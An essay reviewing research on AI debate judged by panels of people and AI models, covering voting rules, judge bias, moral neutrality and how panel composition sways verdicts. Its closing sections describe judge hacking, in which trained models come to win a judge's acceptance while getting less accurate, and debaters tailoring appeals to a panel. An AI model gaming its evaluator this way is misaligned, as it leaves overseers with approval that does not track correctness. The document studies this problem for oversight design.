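The AI panels allow a more direct comparison because, for every debate, the researchers set up two panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges that differed only in one judge's assigned belief. This difference was enough to shift the majority from informed judges to mistaken ones. The number of informed judges fell from two to one on a three-judge panel, and from four to three on a seven-judge panel. The table shows how often each kind of panel reached the right verdict.

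| Panel and rule | Informed majority | Mistaken majority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 83% | 42% | 42 points |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 86% | 44% | 42 points |
| Three AI judges, majority vote | 95% | 12% | 83 points |
| Three AI judges, votes weighted by confidence | 95% | 15% | 80 points |
| Three AI judges, discussion until they agree | 82% | 8% | 74 points |
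| Seven AI judges, majority vote | 92% | 21% | 71 points |
| Seven AI judges, votes weighted by confidence | 81% | 43% | 38 points |

The debate helped both kinds of human panel, but those with a mistaken majority were still wrong more often than right afterward. Under majority voting, they had been right only 19% of the time before the debate, so it corrected many of them. Panels with an informed majority improved from 67% to 83%, and the gap between the two kinds narrowed only from 47 points to 42.

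The 42-point gap between the human panels is a rough estimate. With 36 panels of each kind, it could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The majority who shared a belief could also be two judges or all three. After the debate, informed judges in these experiments were right about 70% of the time and mistaken ones 44%. If they voted independently at those rates, the gap would be about 14 points between panels split two to one and 37 points between panels whose members all shared a belief. The 42-point gap is therefore not a good estimate of what happens when a developer replaces one judge.

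In the AI panels, each comparison replaces exactly one judge, and the verdict nearly always follows the new majority, as one would expect if each judge votes as instructed and the panel counts the votes. The figures show how much a difference between judges can affect a majority verdict, but not how much real members of opposed groups would differ. Larger panels did not solve the problem. Under majority voting, panels of seven were right in 56% of cases and panels of three in 54%, a difference that could be due to chance.

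Of the rules in the table, only confidence weighting on seven-judge AI panels cut the gap sharply. Under this rule, three judges can outvote four if they are more confident. It roughly doubled the accuracy of panels with a mistaken majority, from 21% to 43%, and lowered that of panels with an informed majority by about 11 points. The gap under this rule was already 37 points before the debate, so the debate did not cause the reduction.

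It would be unwise to rely on this result with other judges, because an AI judge's confidence depended more on whether its answer matched its assigned belief than on whether the answer was true. Matching the belief added about 10 points of confidence, while being correct added only 3.5. Judges assigned a false belief were therefore more confident when they answered incorrectly. Among people, the rule could just as well favour the side with the stronger convictions.

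### When the judges talk

In the human discussion experiment, 127 people read a debate, recorded an answer, and then joined an online chat with one to three other judges. A coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Few people changed their answers, and about as many switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

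Discussion did little to close the gap in accuracy between the two groups either. Informed judges were right 73% of the time before it and 71% afterwards, while mistaken judges stayed at 48%. These averages cover all the chats, whatever mixture of beliefs each contained, so they can't show whether discussion between opponents works better than discussion among allies. A few minutes of typing is also a weak test of deliberation compared with a weekend of moderated discussion, but it is closer to what a developer could realistically arrange for thousands of debates.

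The judges became more confident, from an average of 65.8 before the discussion to 71.1 after it. Consultancy raised confidence even more, from 57 to 73, without making people more accurate. Similarly, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that people who checked an AI system's answers by searching online became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. A developer who wants to weight votes by confidence should probably record it straight after the debate, before the judges can reassure one another.

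Carro and colleagues also tried a mixed format in which each person talked with two AI judges, one arguing for each statement. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, a difference that could be due to chance. The two AI judges, who began with opposite assigned beliefs, agreed in about a third of cases both before and after the discussion.

Discussion had a clearer effect when all the members of a panel were AI judges. The judges exchanged arguments over three rounds, and those in the minority were much more likely to change sides than those in the majority. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25.1% of minority judges switched, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the instructions required the judges to agree, 53.8% of minority judges switched, compared with 5.1% of majority judges. Jury researchers see the same pattern in people.

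Requiring agreement also seemed to do harm. On panels that had to agree, the majority's answer was right in 49.0% of cases before discussion, and the panel's verdict was right in 44.0% afterwards. Nearly all the loss occurred on panels with an informed majority. Deadlock could account for most of the 4.9-point drop, because the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong. A developer who calls in another panel after a deadlock might lose much less accuracy.

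Where judges did not have to agree, discussion moved their answers away from their assigned beliefs. On three-judge panels of identical models, the share of judges who were right fell from 97.1% to 84.7% among informed judges and rose from 3.9% to 15.3% among mistaken ones. The verdict nevertheless came to depend more on the panel's majority, as the next table shows. That table gives the share of individual judges who were right before and after discussion, so its figures are not comparable with the panel verdicts in the previous table.

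| AI panel | Informed majority | Mistaken majority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, same model | 66.8% → 68.7% | 34.2% → 31.3% | 33 → 37 points |
| Seven judges, same model | 57.3% → 56.3% | 44.6% → 39.9% | 13 → 16 points |
| Three diverse judges | 72.1% → 79.3% | 47.0% → 47.0% | 25 → 32 points |
| Seven diverse judges | 63.2% → 71.7% | 53.3% → 56.9% | 10 → 15 points |

Some gap is bound to appear, because one judge in each panel has a different belief. On the three-judge panels of identical models, informed and mistaken judges were 93 points apart before discussion, so replacing one of the three should change the panel's average by about 31 points. After discussion they were only 69 points apart, which should have reduced the gap to 23 points, but it rose to 37. The extra 14 points arose because replacing one judge changed the majority, and other judges then adopted the majority's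 answer.

The gap widened in all four kinds of panel. The increases are small and were calculated by subtracting the researchers' figures, without a significance test. But they are evidence against the idea that discussion among AI judges will make a panel depend less on who its members are.

### Does a more varied panel help?

Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The diverse panels used five models from three companies, and each judge had a persona with a randomly chosen disability status, religion, race, gender and political affiliation. Accuracy also rose on diverse three-judge panels, from 59.5% to 63.1%, but that gain could be due to chance after correction for multiple tests. On seven-judge panels of a single model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could also be due to chance.

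Reading the debate had slightly lowered the accuracy of the diverse seven-judge panels, so they ended only 3 points above where they had been before it. The diverse panels were also more accurate than the others at the start, in part because some judges who were told to hold a false belief did not stick to it. Those judges brought correct knowledge to the discussion, which may be what helped the others. Members of real opposed groups who hold a false belief don't also know the right answer.

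Because the models and the personas changed together, the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. The researchers also didn't test voting on diverse panels. Simple voting might have done as well as discussion, with much less computation. They describe their results on panels as preliminary.

The experiment also offers some evidence about which opinions win. On panels of a single model, informed judges in the minority gave up the right answer more often (25.8% on three-judge panels) than mistaken judges in the minority gave up the wrong one (17.7%). On diverse panels, the pattern was reversed (18.7% and 25.8%). The difference on single-model panels is not statistically significant, and the reversal is significant only for the seven-judge panels. The researchers suggest that false positions may be more persuasive when all the judges are alike, which would be a problem for debate,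 since the method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But they acknowledge that the mistaken judges may simply have followed their instructions more rigidly.

### Errors that AI judges share

Besides assigned beliefs, a panel of AI judges can lean the same way because models react to features of a debate that have nothing to do with its merits. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in two versions, with the argument for the true statement either first or second. Claude Sonnet 4 judged about equally well in both, but three small open models did far better when the true statement came first. Informed judges running on Google's Gemma-3-4B, for example, were right 71.6% of the time in that order and 19.8% in the other. If a panel consists of copies of such a model and they all read the same version, the order may decide the verdict. Showing each version to half the panel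 would at least expose the shared error as disagreement among the judges.

Discussion may make such biases worse. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge compare two answers and then argue with a second model that was instructed to disagree. They measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the answers, lengthening one of them, or adding a sentence saying that most people preferred one. On one set of questions, a judge based on a Qwen model gave the same verdict after a swap 77.2% of the time when it judged alone, 69.6% after one exchange with a copy of itself, and 59.4% after one exchange with DeepSeek-V3. Two more rounds of argument did little to restore consistency.

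Ma and colleagues interpret this as discussion amplifying bias. But their measure counts any change of verdict, so it would also fall if arguing with a contrary critic just made the judge erratic. Either way, the verdict becomes less reliable. They also studied one judge with one critic rather than a panel of equals, and they did not test beliefs about the subject in dispute.

Results were better when several models judged separately and another model read all their judgments. This final model's biases were about as large as a single judge's when it picked the best judgment, and smaller when it wrote its own verdict. A developer could use this arrangement to get some benefit from several opinions without letting the judges sway one another. But the final model alone would decide the verdict, and on a moral question its own leanings would determine which opinion prevailed.

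Voting without discussion avoids conformity, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. The simplest panel in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) was one model that judged the same pair of answers several times, with some randomness in its output. On a set of 419 pairs chosen to fool AI judges, the errors of repeated votes were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula Kohli used, five Qwen3 votes are equivalent to little more than one independent vote, and five MiniMax votes to about 1.3. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

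Panels of models from different families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing families is not enough to make errors independent when every model reads the same instructions, which agrees with Kohli's results. Mixed families are still a better choice than copies of one model, since the average correlation Kohli found between models (0.39) is far below those Yang and colleagues found for repeated votes, though the figures come from different tasks.

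More capable judges had fewer of these biases but were not free of them. Swapping the two answers changed 32% of the verdicts of the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.7% of those of MiniMax-M2.7. Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges argue with each other. Weak judges improved substantially when paired with strong ones, in one case by almost 32 points. It is unclear whether good arguments persuaded them. The software recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it could not read a judge's opening verdict, and it kept no record of how often this happened. Anyone who runs panels of AI judges should save every intermediate answer, or an error in processing the votes may look like an effect of discussion.

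### What remains untested on moral questions

All the panels described here judged facts or the quality of answers. Carro and colleagues say that debate experiments mostly use questions with known answers, and they name one exception, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, which some of them co-wrote. Its 145 questions included moral dilemmas and disputed opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. But a single AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate, and the researchers told it to be objective instead of giving it a side. If this account of the field is complete, no AI debate experiment has yet put a moral claim before human panels drawn from opposed groups.

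The human results above may not carry over to such panels. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics so that people would have weak beliefs about them, and before the debate their judges' average confidence was only 58 out of 100. Admitting that supersonic aircraft exist also carries no social risk. Views on COVID-19 are more likely to signal group membership, but judges in that experiment could still settle the claims by looking at the evidence, which they could not do for a conflict between safety and liberty.

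A suitable experiment could keep the paired design of the AI panels, in which two panels read the same debate and differ in one member, but use people from opposed groups and a moral claim. Researchers would measure how often changing that member changed the verdict. They would need about 36 panels of each kind, or 216 people in panels of three, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 31 points in the example of groups A and B, at the usual level of significance. Detecting an 11-point effect, like the one on the American appeals courts, would take more than 300 panels of each kind. If the judges vote without conferring, researchers could assemble these panels afterwards from individual votes, as Carro and colleagues did. To learn what discussion adds, they would have to bring the judges together.

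## Should a verdict on a moral question be independent of the judges' commitments?

Comparing panels that differ in one member could show how much a moral verdict depends on who judges, but not how much it should. On a factual claim, a developer wants the judges to follow the evidence, whatever group they belong to. On the handgun ban, a judge who has understood every argument still has to weigh safety against liberty, which she can only do using her own commitments. Eliminating the composition effect would not be enough to make the verdicts useful for training an AI system, since deciding by coin toss would also eliminate it.

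### Equal say, proportional say or the right answer

Suppose again that after a debate 80% of A judges and 30% of B judges vote yes. Some people think a fair procedure should return the same verdict whichever group is larger. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, defends such a principle for AI systems that answer political questions. Without claiming that opposing opinions are equally good, he argues that the people who hold them deserve equal respect, so each side should count the same unless we know more. By that standard, the verdict depends on the average of the two groups' yes rates, which is 55%, so the claim wins however many judges come from each group.

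Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, add an argument from the philosopher John Rawls. He thought people should choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own position in society, so that nobody could tailor the rules in their own favor. People who didn't know which group they would belong to might well want the smaller one protected.

She might also reason that she would be more likely to end up in the larger group, and so prefer to count each person equally. On this view, a verdict should reflect the values of the people it affects, in proportion to their numbers. If only 20% of a city's residents belong to A, and residents would vote as the judges do, 40% of them favour the claim, so it should lose. Giving the two groups equal weight would overrule most of the city. People who take this view accept that a verdict can change when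 the population does, but they object to a pool of judges that doesn't match the population, such as one that is 70% A and votes 65% yes.

Others believe that some answers to moral questions are better than others and that a panel's job is to find the better ones. The philosopher David Estlund points out that if fairness were all we wanted from a political procedure, we could flip a coin. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance. Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* that large, inclusive groups can decide well because their members approach a problem in different ways. On this view, balance is useful only if it helps a panel find the right answer, and it may get in the way when one side is wrong.

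The Fairness Doctrine drew a similar complaint in American broadcasting. As *AI's Political Architecture* recounts, the 1949 doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial political issues and present contrasting views. Critics said that neutrality risked false equivalence by giving fringe opinions as much airtime as well-supported ones. Many people also believe that the doctrine led stations to avoid controversy altogether. An editor can ask scientists which opinions are fringe on a factual question, but calling a moral opinion fringe either means that few people hold it, which doesn't make it wrong, or already takes a side.

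### A vote on slavery

Slavery is a hard case for anyone who favours balance, because almost everybody now agrees which side was wrong. If five slaveholders and five abolitionists sat on a panel to decide whether to abolish it, and all ten voted with their side, equal group weighting would give 50%, a deadlock. A concurrent majority, which requires most of each group to agree, would produce no verdict either. Slavery would then continue if the law stays as it is when there is no verdict.

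Congress held a real vote of this kind in February 1819, on whether to admit Missouri to the Union as a free state. In the House of Representatives, northern members voted 86 to 10 in favour and southern members 66 to 1 against. The table shows the result of applying three rules to those votes.

| Rule | Support for a free Missouri | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 87 of 163 members (53%) | Passes |
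| Equal group weighting | Average of 90% in the North and 1% in the South (46%) | Fails |
| Concurrent majority | Most northern members, one southern member | No verdict |

The House used a simple majority, so the measure passed there. The Senate, where every state has two votes whatever its population, rejected it with the help of five northern senators.

The idea of a concurrent majority owes much to the same conflict. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice-president, argues in *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States* that legitimate government can't rest on the numerical majority alone and must give each interest a veto. He wanted to protect the southern states, whose economy depended on slavery, from a more populous North. A veto could equally protect a persecuted minority, so this history doesn't refute the rule, but it is a reason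 not to assume that the smaller group is the more vulnerable one.

Proportional representation does no better in this case unless it includes everyone affected. Enslaved people had no vote in 1819, but the Constitution counted three-fifths of them when allotting House seats, which gave the slave states more votes than their free population alone would have given them. The imaginary panel also leaves them out. If it had a third group of enslaved people who all voted for abolition, equal group weighting would give 67% in favour instead of 50%. The deadlock therefore arose partly from which groups were counted as sides, although a concurrent-majority rule would still have blocked reform.

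### When the developer doesn't know who is wrong

Defenders of balance can reply that the slavery case relies on hindsight. A developer who puts a current moral dispute to a panel cannot know which side later generations will condemn. If she gives more weight to the side she thinks is right, her own commitments decide the verdict, and many slaveholders were as sure of their commitments as she is of hers. Estlund similarly argues that knowing better than others does not by itself entitle an expert to rule.

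This is a good reason not to pick the winner by hand, but it doesn't show that equal weighting is the best rule. Suppose the two groups always oppose each other and are equally united, so that equal weighting always ends in a tie and the developer tosses a coin. She will be right half the time. If the larger group is right in 60% of such disputes, she would do better by following it, even though she could never tell in advance which disputes it would get wrong.

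Landemore's argument gives some reason to expect a large and varied public to do better than chance. It gives much less reason to trust the majority in a judge pool. Those judges may all think alike, and they may be the majority only because of where the developer advertised. To rely on the majority with any confidence, the developer would need evidence that the larger side is more often right, and moral questions have no answer key against which to check this.

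A veto also isn't neutral just because the developer doesn't know which side is mistaken. A concurrent majority favours whichever outcome takes effect when the groups disagree. It would have kept slavery where slavery was legal and let abolitionists stop its introduction where it was illegal. The developer can still ask which mistake would be harder to undo, and choose what happens after a deadlock accordingly.

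### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray defines equal respect in a way that developers can measure. When asked about a controversial topic, an AI system should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. People who disagree with the answer's conclusion can still approve of it, because survey respondents judge only whether it represents their view fairly among others.

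For two sides, let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be their approval of an answer *y*. First discard every answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more and the other no less. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, *P*. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|, for *y* in *P*.

The frontier matters because both sides can approve equally of a bad answer. If 30% of each side approve of a refusal to answer, the gap is zero, but the refusal is no longer on the frontier once someone writes an answer that both sides like better.

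Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed policies, including abortion and gun control. Each person stated a position on four of the policies and rated one AI answer about each on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers that argued for one side averaged about 0.75 from people on that side and less than 0.5 from people on the other. Answers with a short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal one. Of the eight types of answer, these balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues.

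Balance reduced approval more on some subjects than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer presented both sides instead of only theirs. The researchers attribute large drops like this to people disapproving of any inclusion of the other side. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

To apply the definition to a panel, a developer would need judges from each side of the particular question and would have to give the two sides equal weight, however few judges one of them had. The harder problem is that a verdict has to name a winner and can't present both sides. Suppose each judge approves only of the verdict she voted for. Then 80% of A and 30% of B approve of a yes, while 20% of A and 70% of B approve of a no. Neither verdict is better for both groups, so both are on the frontier.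 The gap in approval between the groups is 50 points either way, so the definition gives no basis for choosing between the verdicts.

The two gaps are equal whatever the numbers, because everyone who doesn't vote yes votes no. A verdict drops off the frontier only when majorities of both A and B prefer the other. For a yes-or-no question, maximum equal approval therefore amounts to a concurrent majority.

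Stray and colleagues also consider choosing the answer with the highest approval from whichever side likes it less. Under that rule yes wins, by 30% to 20%. With two groups and a yes-or-no vote, this rule always agrees with equal group weighting, because the lower figure for yes exceeds the lower figure for no exactly when the groups' average support for yes is above 50%. They found that the choice of formula hardly changed which AI answers came out as neutral, but for a panel it can determine whether there is a verdict at all.

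A developer could stay closer to Stray's idea by asking the judges to rate a written opinion that names a winner and sets out the loser's case. A judge who voted against the handgun ban might still agree that an opinion upholding it had treated her side fairly. But her approval would be evidence of how well the opinion was written, and the developer could not use it to decide which debater to reward.

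Stray and colleagues discuss a more basic objection, that treating two sides equally when one oppresses the other preserves the status quo. They reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, which benefit when each side's approval counts equally. They add that favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that opponents often dispute which of them has the power. The Missouri vote is a counterexample to the first reply, since the southern members were the smaller side. The researchers accept that one side's approval should perhaps sometimes count for more, but do not say when.

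Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that true neutrality is neither feasible nor universally desirable, partly because people understand it differently. The handgun example gives this some support, because both of Stray and colleagues' formulas treat A and B symmetrically, yet one returns a yes and the other returns nothing.

### Choosing the jury openly

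Someone who wants a verdict to represent the people affected has to say who those people are and how many seats they get. Machine learning developers usually make that choice without noticing. They pay people to label examples, take the majority label, and train a model on the result, so the largest group of labellers prevails.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a way to make the choice explicit. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model predicts how each rater would judge a new comment. The developer specifies a jury of twelve, for instance six women and six men split evenly among four racial groups. The software draws matching raters at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same make-up and reports the median result.

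The software can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. A developer could use the same search on a debate panel to find verdicts that would change if one judge were replaced. She could also vary the panel's composition by subject, as some jury designers might add women when a comment is about women.

Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries. In the 16 sets of choices they could analyse, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that among the original raters. About 14% of the juries' decisions differed from a standard classifier's, mostly on comments that divided the raters more than average. Some of this difference may be due to the model rather than the choice of jurors, because the juries used a different model that predicted individual raters better (an average error of 0.61 points instead of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to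 4). Running the new model with the original mix of raters would have separated the two effects.

The method lets whoever sets up the jury choose its proportions, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could exclude a relevant group on purpose or use the jury to avoid blame for a decision. They recommend publishing the jury's composition. The jurors are also only predictions based on past ratings and cannot confer, and nobody has shown that such a model could predict how a person would respond to a debate.

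Later researchers have asked the same question about language models' answers. Stray and colleagues describe a measure by Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) that scores an answer by the share of mainstream perspectives it includes. Adding another perspective always improves that score, but under maximum equal approval the answer can lose the support of people who object to the addition. Stray and colleagues could not use an earlier dataset, PRISM, because its participants wrote their own questions and did not state their positions on the issues. A developer who wants to compare groups of judges has to show them the same debates and record their positions on the issues.

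### Which division should a panel balance?

A panel with equal numbers from each party may be lopsided by religion, which may predict votes better than party does on a question such as assisted suicide. A panel that includes every combination of *k* two-way divisions needs at least 2ᵏ judges, so it needs at least 8 to cover party, religion and sex, and at least 32 to cover age and education as well.

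Even large pools of raters contain few people with some combinations of traits. Among the 11,262 raters in Gordon and colleagues' test data, only 54 were Hispanic, male and conservative. The researchers had to drop about 4% of the moderators' specifications for jurors because the moderators had requested more people with a particular combination than the data contained.

The developer needs far fewer judges if she balances each division separately. Four are enough for party, religion and sex:

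- a religious Democratic woman;
- a secular Democratic man;
- a religious Republican man;
- a secular Republican woman.

The panel is split two and two by party, by religion and by sex, and each combination of any two of these traits appears once. But four of the eight possible combinations of all three are missing. The panel has no religious Republican woman, for example, which matters if such women vote in a way that party, religion and sex, taken separately, would not predict.

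Balancing a panel on a trait is worthwhile only if that trait predicts votes on the question under debate, and a developer may not know beforehand which traits do. Stray and colleagues avoided guessing by dividing people according to their position on each issue. Those positions often didn't fit the usual liberal and conservative combinations of views, and views on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to the main political divide.

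If a developer divides her judges in the same way, half of them will favour each side before the debate starts, and the verdict will depend on whose minds the debate changes. She also has to decide which positions deserve a side of their own. If every position got one, an opinion held by 2% of the public could get as many seats as one held by 98%. Stray and colleagues suggest a threshold from voting theory. If there is room for *k* positions, any view shared by at least 1/*k* of the population should be represented, so with room for five, a fifth of the population is enough. This combines the two ideas of fairness, because a group's size determines whether it gets a side, but every side then counts equally.

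A developer could instead let an algorithm find the division, as X does in Community Notes, which publishes notes that raters with different viewpoints find helpful. In *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that the viewpoint scale the algorithm learns closely matched the main political division in each of 13 countries. In the United States that division was between left and right, but in Japan and Brazil it also involved attitudes towards elites. A developer who used this method in several countries would therefore balance different groups in each.

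The algorithm also approves few notes on the subjects that divide people most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation in the United States qualified for publication, compared with 6% of notes about presidential candidates and political parties. The algorithm would probably also rarely produce a verdict in a moral debate chosen because it divides the public.

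### Equal say without equal results

Even when a rule gives opposed groups an equal say, one may lose more often than the other. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes that Community Notes contributors proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. Contributors wrote about 1.5 times as many notes on posts by Republicans as on posts by Democrats, and the notes on Republican posts were about 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful (10.4% against 6.8%). Together, these differences led the system to flag as misleading 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

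Renault and colleagues argue that biased raters can't explain this. If Democrats had outnumbered Republicans among the contributors, the requirement for agreement across viewpoints should have reduced the imbalance. Instead, the Republican share rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of those rated helpful. Judging by a random sample of 474,394 posts, Republicans also did not post more than Democrats. The researchers conclude that Republicans shared more misleading content.

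Contributors still choose which posts to write about, and a rule for combining ratings can't correct for posts that nobody checked. But a larger share of the notes on Republican posts won agreement, whereas one would expect a smaller share if Democratic contributors had been searching those posts for weak pretexts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a gap in the same direction. Among annotated posts, 12.9% of those by right-leaning Americans had a note rated helpful, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning Americans. They caution that their figures cover only posts still online, and that left-leaning users may have been quicker to delete posts after a note appeared.

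A defender of equal say for each group can accept unequal results, because the principle concerns how votes count rather than how often each side wins. For factual claims, a developer could have experts check a sample of the verdicts to see whether the imbalance was deserved, but she can't do that for moral claims. If her balanced panels keep rejecting claims that group A favours, she can at least look at how A's own judges voted. Where most of them also rejected the claim, group B did not impose the verdict on them.

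## What changes when debaters aim their arguments at the panel?

Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues used off-the-shelf AI models as debaters and told them which side to argue, without training them to persuade their judges. Debaters trained on a panel's verdicts learn to use whatever arguments win with that panel, so a developer's choice of judges and voting rule affects how they learn to argue as well as who wins each debate.

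### An appeal that pleases one group

Suppose again that 80% of A judges and 30% of B judges vote yes after a debate. The debater arguing for yes can add an appeal, perhaps praise for people like A's members, that raises support to 90% among A judges but lowers it to 15% among B judges.

| What the debater needs | Without the appeal | With the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from a pool that is 70% A | 65% | 67.5% |
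| Votes from a pool that is 30% A | 45% | 37.5% |
| A high average of the two groups, weighted equally | 55% | 52.5% |
| Support in the less favourable group, for a concurrent majority | 30% | 15% |

If A makes up a share *a* of the pool, the appeal changes the debater's total vote by 10*a* − 15(1 − *a*) points, which is a gain whenever *a* is above 60%. A debater rewarded for votes from the 70% pool will therefore learn to use the appeal, but will learn to avoid it if the groups are weighted equally.

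The arithmetic is the same if the appeal is a sound argument. Suppose the 10 and the 15 points come from accurate crime figures that B judges resent hearing. Equal group weighting would train the debater to leave the figures out, while a pool made up mostly of A judges would reward it for including them. Equal weighting discourages arguments that divide the groups, whether or not they are sound.

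These figures are shares of votes, but a developer may reward only wins. In that case, with a very large panel, the appeal would make no difference in the first three rows, because it doesn't move any of their percentages across 50%. On a small panel, any vote could decide the result. With two A judges and one B judge, the appeal raises the chance of a yes verdict from 74% to 84%, but with one A judge and two B judges, it lowers the chance from 43% to 25%.

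A developer who uses these two kinds of panel equally often removes the incentive to make the appeal only if the debater can't tell which panel it has. In that case, the appeal lowers the average chance of a yes from 58% to 54%. A debater that can tell will make the appeal before one panel and drop it before the other. The developer would therefore have to hide the panel's composition. This is harder if judges may question the debaters, as they could in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, because a question can reveal which side the judge is on.

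### What other voting rules reward

UK AISI describes the problem of fallible human judges as one of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested players produce good results. On this view, debaters face different temptations under each voting rule.

Under a concurrent majority, the debater arguing for yes gains nothing from more group A votes once it has most of that group, so it should try to persuade group B. If the developer treats a missing verdict as a rejection, the opponent has an easier task. It only needs to keep one group opposed, which it can do by making the claim look like the other group's cause. Requiring unanimity to accept a claim creates a similar incentive, because the opponent needs to win over only one judge and can target whoever seems easiest to persuade.

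Confidence weighting rewards a debater for making its supporters surer, even if nobody changes sides. With the weights given earlier, raising one supporter's confidence from 60% to 90% helps a debater more than converting two opponents who are 60% sure. The "surprisingly popular" rule favours an answer that gets more votes than judges predicted, so a debater could gain by telling the judges that most people will reject its answer. A debater scored by changes of mind gains almost nothing from judges who already agree with it, but it must avoid losing them.

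A bridging rule like the one in Community Notes gives little weight to an appeal that only one group likes, but its formula does not distinguish a good reason that both groups accept from a trick that works on both.

### How human debaters adapt to judges

Competitive debaters have faced these incentives for decades. In American policy debate, a school and university format in which two teams argue about government policy, many judges publish a statement of how they decide debates. It may cover how fast they let people speak, which kinds of argument they dislike and what they think a team must prove. Teams read the statement beforehand and adapt their case to it. Some of this is harmless, such as speaking more slowly for a judge who can't follow fast speech. But a team may also drop its best argument because the judge has said she never votes for that kind.

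At some tournaments, teams also rank the available judges, and the organizers try to assign judges whom both teams ranked highly and about equally. This protects a team from a judge who favours its opponent, much as removing jurors protects a party at trial. But unpopular judges then rarely sit in important debates, so the competitors influence who judges them. A developer who let AI debaters rank judges, or who dropped judges whose verdicts she found odd, could narrow her pool in a similar way.

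Judges on a policy debate panel usually cast separate ballots without conferring, and the team with more ballots wins. A team facing three judges with different tastes can therefore give up on one and write its speeches for the other two. In British Parliamentary debate, a university format with four teams, the judges discuss the debate and try to agree on a ranking, voting only if they can't. Losing one judge completely may hurt a team more here, because that judge can argue against it in the discussion. A debater may also gain by giving a sympathetic judge a short, memorable reason to repeat to the others. Conferring panels could therefore reward arguments that are easy to repeat, whether or not they are correct.

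Tournament records could show whether judges' politics affect their ballots, but simply comparing the ballots of conservative and liberal judges would be misleading. These judges hear different debates when teams help choose the judge and adapt their arguments to suit that judge. Even a judge who votes evenly may have caused both teams to avoid half the available arguments.

Mock jury research gives some idea of how well a debater could predict its judges' votes. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 410 people fill in a questionnaire and then decide a case about an employee's dismissal. Three professional jury consultants, using only the questionnaires and deciding by majority vote, correctly predicted the verdicts of 69.3% of 137 jurors. A fairly simple statistical model trained on the other 273 jurors got 81.8% right.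 Always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 57% of the time.

The questionnaire suited the case unusually well because it asked about workplace fairness and discrimination, and Murthy and colleagues left out jurors who sided with neither party. Still, a debater who knew a few facts about each judge could probably guess many of their leanings. This would not necessarily make verdicts worse. When Rahman and colleagues told their debaters whom an AI judge was imitating, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, though those debaters had not been trained to use the information.

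### Winning more often without being right more often

Judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, can happen without opposed groups or even a debate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model on a judge's verdicts fails structurally when the judge sees a proposed answer but no reference answer, because the verdict doesn't reliably reflect whether the answer is correct.

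Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems. Wang trained small language models to write solutions that an AI judge would accept, then checked the solutions against the correct answers. The table gives results for the smallest model on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 training steps. The three judges are all Qwen2.5 models and differ in size, measured by number of parameters.

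| Judge's parameters | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The weakest judge ended up accepting everything, while the model it was training got worse at mathematics. The largest judge was much harder to fool, but it still accepted more answers though accuracy did not improve. In one case, it accepted a larger model's solution that was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

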